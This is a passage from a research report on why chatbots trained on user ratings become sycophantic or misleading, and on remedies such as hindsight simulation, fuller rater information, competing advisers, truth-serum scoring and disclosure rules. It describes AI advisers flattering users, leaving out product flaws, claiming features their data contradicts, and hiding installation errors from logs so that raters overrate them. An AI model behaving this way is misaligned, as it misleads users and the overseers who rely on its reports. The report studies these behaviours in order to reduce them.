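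People trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation, before it had any track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human persuaders. GPT-5 was not significantly more persuasive after four correct answers. This suggests that errors reduced people's trust more than correct answers increased it.

The human persuaders were at a disadvantage because they often knew little about the question and had to argue against their own answer 48% of the time. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. The comparison therefore does not show that people would prefer an AI to a well-informed human adviser. Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants rated the advice higher if they thought a person had written it, but the label did not change how much the advice affected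 their judgements.

### Credulous and sophisticated users

Few people in these experiments seem to have understood their adviser as well as the sophisticated user does. After four wrong answers with feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment knew that the assistant was unreliable and could learn to discount it. But they had not worked out its incentive. When asked why it was unreliable, they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception almost equally likely.

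People come closest to the sophisticated user when they repeat a task and soon find out whether the advice was right, as a student does when checking an AI's answers against a textbook. Knowledge of the subject also helps. When participants in the third experiment felt sure about a question and received no feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When participants were unsure, Jones and colleagues found that being right gave the assistant no such advantage.

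Without feedback or knowledge, people behave more like the credulous user, even if they have some doubts. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants thought the assistant with the perfect record had made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three about equally often. The blender shopper is in a similar position, with only a single result that comes long after the advice.

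People also seem credulous when they ask whether they behaved well. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair. Those who thought their chatbot more objective were more strongly affected by its sycophancy.

Financial decisions and estimates are harder to classify. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that some people may have allowed for the chatbot's sycophancy, but participants who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded to the ordinary chatbot much as everyone else did. Frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings than occasional users did, which could mean that experience helps people interpret advice. But a credulous user would also have moved if the chatbot had told her something new, so good results in these tasks are not necessarily a sign of sophistication.

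The people whose ratings train a chatbot usually also don't learn how its advice turned out, so even raters who would judge it shrewdly after seeing the results may rate it as a credulous user would.

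## Changing when and how the adviser is rewarded

People usually rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so one remedy is to ask them later. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would mean letting people make bad decisions to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the outcomes, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After a shopper has talked to the assistant and made her choice, a language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the TV she bought has the resolution she needed. She rates the assistant only after learning this.

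### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

RLHS replaces the foresight value with the hindsight value. The simulator, instead of the shopper, now predicts how her choice will turn out, and the developer can keep that prediction independent of the adviser by not showing the simulator the conversation. Making her more hopeful, which was enough to raise the foresight value, raises the hindsight value only if it changes what she does.

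In the original two-feature example, where a blender is worth 2 with both features and −1 otherwise, this change makes the adviser state a flaw whenever there is one, because selling a noisy blender would give it a reward of −1. Even a credulous shopper then gains 0.5 on average. This works only if she acts on the advice, because otherwise the outcome, and so the adviser's reward, would be the same whether or not it was honest.

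The simulator does not have to be accurate. Suppose it mistakes a flawed blender for a perfect one, or the reverse, with probability e, whatever the adviser said. By the present author's calculation, selling her the noisy blender then earns the adviser

2e − (1 − e) = 3e − 1

on average. This is negative as long as e is below 1/3, so the adviser still mentions the noise and she still gains the full 0.5. Errors with a pattern do more damage. If the simulator assumes that every blender of one brand is quiet, training will favour that brand. But the adviser cannot make the error any larger by what it tells the shopper, whereas it can always inflate her hopes.

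Liang and colleagues tested this by changing the simulator, using the same reinforcement learning method to train Llama-2-7b each time. Shoppers' average utility was −0.71 when Llama-2-7b was trained on immediate ratings, and 0.18 when it was trained with outcomes simulated by a model ten times larger. It was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7b simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately.

The benefit also extended beyond shopping, even though all of the training conversations were about products. On a set of tests for made-up content, Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training.

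### The study with 200 people

Simulated shoppers supplied the ratings in those experiments, so Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8b with real people. Each of the 200 participants used one version for a single shopping task, which required a product with a particular feature. They chose which questions to ask and read replies that the model had written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

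| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The differences in the last three rows are far too large to be due to chance. This report calculates that the difference in the first row is about a third of its standard error, so people could not tell the two assistants apart when they read the advice. A company that compared them on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Participants' immediate ratings were correlated with their true utility when they used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not when they used the other assistant.

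Although the study had 200 participants, it was narrow because it covered only ten shopping tasks. Participants spent none of their own money, and the outcome they saw was a line of text about a feature they had been told to want. The study shows that people revise their ratings when they learn that an assistant misled them, which had been in doubt, but not how they would rate a real product after using it for a month.

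### When the user doesn't buy

Non-buyers in the study learned nothing new before their second rating. Training that also gives non-buyers no new information before they rate again cannot penalise an adviser for talking people out of good products.

This matters in the earlier example of a shopper who planned to buy a blender worth 1 with at least one feature and −2 with neither, and whose adviser talked her out of two good blenders for every bad one. Showing outcomes only to buyers changes nothing here. She doesn't buy, never learns that the blender was good, and still believes that the adviser saved her 0.5. If she also learned what the rejected blender was like, talking her out of a good one would earn the adviser −1. It would then mention a flaw only when the blender had neither feature, and she would gain 0.5 on average. (These calculations are the present author's.)

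A buyer can also fail to notice bad advice. In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a shopper needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant tells her that only the $950 one does. She buys it and the racks adjust, so she sees no reason to complain. Her utility is 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1, but her rating doesn't reflect the loss because she doesn't know about it.

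A simulator can fill this gap more easily than real life can, because it can show raters every option, including those they rejected. Liang and colleagues also tested this approach, which they call oracle hindsight. A shop that relied on real outcomes could approximate it with reports from other customers who bought the product.

Some decisions also take a long time to show their results. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping too soon shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows. If each week counts for 10% less than the week before, their formula implies that a rating after ten weeks could miss up to 31% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice, while a rating after fifty weeks could miss less than 0.5%. Ten weeks is long enough to judge advice about buying a blender but may be too short for advice about leaving a job. The simulator would also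 have to predict a year of someone's career, which is much harder than looking up a resolution.

Having raters judge advice in hindsight also doesn't remove the reward for agreeing with them if they like agreement for its own sake. The trial registered by Caprini and colleagues should help to settle whether they do.

### Showing raters more of what happened

A developer could instead leave the timing alone and show raters the facts that the adviser had. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of an AI's work. In its main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer and the rater sees a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

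Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5, because the user will find it later. Skipping the installation is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, and raters value it correctly. One that hides errors is worth only 0.5. But if raters give a probability p to a silent log concealing a failure, they value the silence at −5p, and so value this assistant at

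0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5p = 3 − 2.5p.

This is higher than 1 unless p is at least 0.8, so raters would have to be very suspicious of silence to stop training from favouring the assistant that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues trained a simple agent on their own version of this problem, and its behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

They also prove a general result for cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater. A rater's overestimate is the amount by which her valuation exceeds the true value, and her underestimate is the amount by which it falls short. For any way of behaving,

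average valuation − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If the behaviour that raters value most has a higher valuation but a lower true value than the behaviour that is truly best, then valuation minus true value is larger for the raters' favourite. The favourite must therefore produce larger overestimates, smaller underestimates or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimates deceptive inflation. They use the term overjustification when an AI reduces underestimates in a way that makes it do its job less well.

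Suspicious raters lead to overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the assistant can produce a long log that the user would rather not read. If raters tend to assume that no message means nothing was done, training favours the long log. A shopping assistant trained by such raters might list every specification of a blender to prove that it had checked.

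If raters could see both features of the blender, they could judge what the adviser's statement would lead a shopper to do, without waiting for her to use it. Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the experiment on long stories supports this approach, because training improved the model's accuracy once both the model and its reward model had the full text. However, these ratings would be expensive, because annotators would need time to read a product page for every answer. Users who supply thumbs-up ratings will rarely read one. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise in which a developer combines a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones.

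Lang and colleagues also try to correct the ratings afterwards. If a developer knows what raters believe when they see a silent log, it can infer what they value from their choices. In four test settings, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training with this correction found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. When two different events produce the same log, the ratings show only how raters value the two on average, and more data cannot separate them. The method also needs an accurate account of what each rater believes, which would be hard for a developer to get from the public.

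### Letting advisers compete

The remedies discussed so far change how a developer trains one adviser. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user could do well with several advisers, even if all of them are misaligned, because no single adviser would control what she learns. Each adviser i has a payoff Uᵢ(a, y) that depends on the user's action a and the state y. The main assumption is that some weighted average of these payoffs, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's utility.

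In their example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every system favours treatments that work, but also favours its sponsor's drugs. No single system shares the doctor's aims, but the systems' biases cancel out when averaged.

Under this assumption, the user's average utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, provided that such an adviser could tell her the best action. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to ideal advice, so the weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high as it would be if one of them did switch. That average is within ε of the user's utility both in equilibrium and after the switch, so her equilibrium utility can be lower by at most 2ε.

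In a courtroom example, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor earns the same as the judge if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, while the defence lawyer earns the same as the judge if she acquits and 0 if she convicts. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so the assumption holds exactly.

Suppose each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist. The prosecutor calls every defendant guilty, since the judge would convict without further evidence. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which is just few enough for the judge to acquit everyone in that group. The judge earns 5/3 on average, the same as if she ignored both lawyers and always convicted. The prosecutor earns only 2/3, but could earn 4/3 by proving who is guilty. Once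 he takes the defence lawyer's strategy into account, he has a reason to reveal everything, and the judge then earns 2.

Competition helps much less if all the advisers have the same bias. Suppose assistants at two shops each earn 1 whenever the shopper buys the two-feature blender. No average of their payoffs depends on whether the blender is any good, and by the present author's calculation ε is at least 1.5. The theorem then allows the shopper to lose up to 3, although perfect advice is worth only 0.5 to her. Chatbots trained to please their users may well share a bias too, in which case asking three of them would add little to asking one.

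The assumption is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose the shopper also consults a rival adviser that earns 1 when she does not buy, and that both advisers may state only true facts. The rival mentions a flaw whenever there is one, so she buys only perfect blenders and gains 0.5. No average of the two payoffs resembles hers, but the rival has a reason to tell her what the salesman leaves out. (This example is also the present author's.)

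Collina and colleagues tested their assumption by having a language model judge ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of a prompt. They compared the results with its judgements under the original prompt. The best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording. For films, with real viewers' average ratings as the target, the error was 71% to 75% lower. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single rewording.

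These results support a weaker claim than the theorem requires. They measure the average error, whereas ε is the largest error across all actions and states. Many of the simulated advisers also aimed at the same target, so their errors are more likely to cancel than the biases of rival companies.

The theory also makes the strong assumption that the user knows how every adviser chooses its messages and draws the right conclusions from them. In another version of the model, she uses only one adviser, the one that would give her the highest utility. The shoppers who gave ratings of 3.74 and 3.69 could not have made that choice from their first impressions. If companies compete for users who choose by first impressions, they have a reason to train for perceived helpfulness. Competition on published outcomes, such as return rates, would be closer to the model.

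The theorem also does not cover an adviser rewarded only on the transcript, because its payoff does not depend on what the user does. The theorem may still apply to the companies that train such advisers, if they care about the user's action and choose the training accordingly.

### Comparing an answer with the model's other answers

A developer can also remove the user's approval from the reward without knowing the right answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) does this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

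The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, after a user has stated an opinion on it. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". Its score is the sum of two parts:

- for the answer, the logarithm of (share of responses that gave it / share that the group predicted)
- for the prediction, a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted shares and the actual ones

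Suppose 70% of the responses are "true" and every response includes a prediction that 60% would be. The answer "true" then earns log(0.7/0.6) = 0.15 and "false" earns log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29. The rule rewards answers that are more common than predicted, not necessarily the majority answer. If every prediction had been 80%, "true" would have earned −0.13 and "false" 0.41.

Honest answers tend to be more common than predicted because each one is evidence about the others. A response that concludes "true" should predict more "true" answers among the others than one that concludes "false". The average prediction combines both, so it tends to be too low for whichever answer is more common. A response that only repeats the user's opinion provides no evidence about what the others concluded. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, such a response receives less reward on average than an honest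 one, even if some of the others are sycophantic too.

The proof relies on three assumptions. First, the responses behave like survey respondents who share the same prior beliefs, each have private evidence and maximise their scores. Second, each response's evidence is informative about the other responses' evidence. Third, sycophancy affects only the final answer, which a response either takes from its own evidence or copies from the user, so the proof does not cover a model whose reasoning has already shifted towards the user's view. The theorem also compares rewards and does not prove that training will reduce sycophancy, as the paper acknowledges.

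In the main experiment, the researchers asked a three-billion-parameter model 100 test questions, with and without a user's opinion. The opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without one fell by two points, which could easily be due to chance.

Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training on four other models, three of which showed little change on these questions. The fourth improved under one of the two prompts, but only in a version from partway through training that the researchers had picked using the correct answers. They used this earlier version because the model later collapsed into giving the same answer with or without the opinion. Results were better in longer conversations, where all five models held their position for more turns on average, three of them significantly so.

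It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score, which the theory does not explain. A related rule with a stronger guarantee of truthfulness for small groups brought no significant improvement. A simpler rule that uses no predictions did about as well as the truth serum. Each version had only one training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

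When correct answers are available, a model can be trained to give them whatever the user says. This method reduced the share of changed answers to 1% and used about one-eightieth as much computation as the truth serum. The truth serum is therefore most useful for questions without known answers, but all of these tests used questions with known answers. The truth serum also rewards a model for reporting its own belief, so it cannot correct a mistake that most of the responses share.

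The method also would not stop an adviser from leaving facts out, even though it removes the reward for siding with the user. If all 64 responses about a noisy blender mentioned the ice, and all predicted that the others would too, each would score 0 and training would change nothing.

### Fixing which facts the adviser must state

A disclosure rule removes that choice. Fishman and Hagerty's work supports limiting a speaker's discretion, and an earlier calculation showed that a duty to report on the ice raises the shopper's gain from 0 to 0.25. A longer list of required facts would tell her more but give her more to read. To compare the options, the present author assumed that reading each fact costs her c in effort:

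| Rule | Her gain | If c = 0.1 | If c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report on the ice | 0.25 − c | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Report on the ice, then the noise | 0.5 − 1.5c | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| State one feature, a flaw if there is one | 0.5 − c | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Under the second rule she can stop reading if the blender doesn't crush ice, so she reads 1.5 facts on average. When c is 0.3, the longer report is worth reading but the short one is not, because knowing about the ice is of limited use to her unless she also knows about the noise.

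The third rule does best in both columns, but it is the easiest to evade. Real products have many small flaws, so an adviser could satisfy the rule by mentioning that a blender comes in only two colours. Someone would have to decide which flaws matter, and that depends on the shopper. It may work better to let her name the features she needs and require the adviser to say whether each is present, absent or unknown.

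"Unknown" has to be one of the permitted answers. In the earlier variant where the adviser had noise data for only a fraction k of blenders, a sophisticated shopper gained the larger of 0.25 and k/2. If the adviser must report on both features and admit when it has no data, her gain rises to 0.25 + 0.25k. When k is 0.8, that is 0.45 instead of 0.40, and a credulous shopper gains just as much. (These figures leave out the effort of reading.)

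Such a rule needs enforcement, since the assistants trained in the simulated marketplace claimed that products had features even when this contradicted their own tables. Checking is relatively easy when the shop has a table of features, because a program can compare each answer with it. Checking advice about a quarrel or a career is much harder, because nobody has a list of the relevant facts.

### What developers have said

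Lang and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' feedback, including ratings from people who had not seen the web pages the chatbot had read. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised changes such as giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on such ratings.

Long-term satisfaction is closer to a hindsight rating, but the two differ if users never find out how their decisions turned out. A user may stay grateful for years to a chatbot that talked them out of a good job. A company could also measure long-term satisfaction by whether people keep using the product, as Meta did when it checked that hearts predicted later activity, but that is an even weaker measure of the quality of the advice. Tests before release can stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but they don't change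 the reward that produced it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published documents that set out how their models should behave, and Lang and colleagues mention that such documents can guide the people or models that judge answers. How much they help depends on what the judges can see. A judge told to mark down flattery can recognise gushing praise in the answer, but a judge told to mark down overconfidence also needs to know how strong the adviser's evidence was, which she can't learn from the answer alone.
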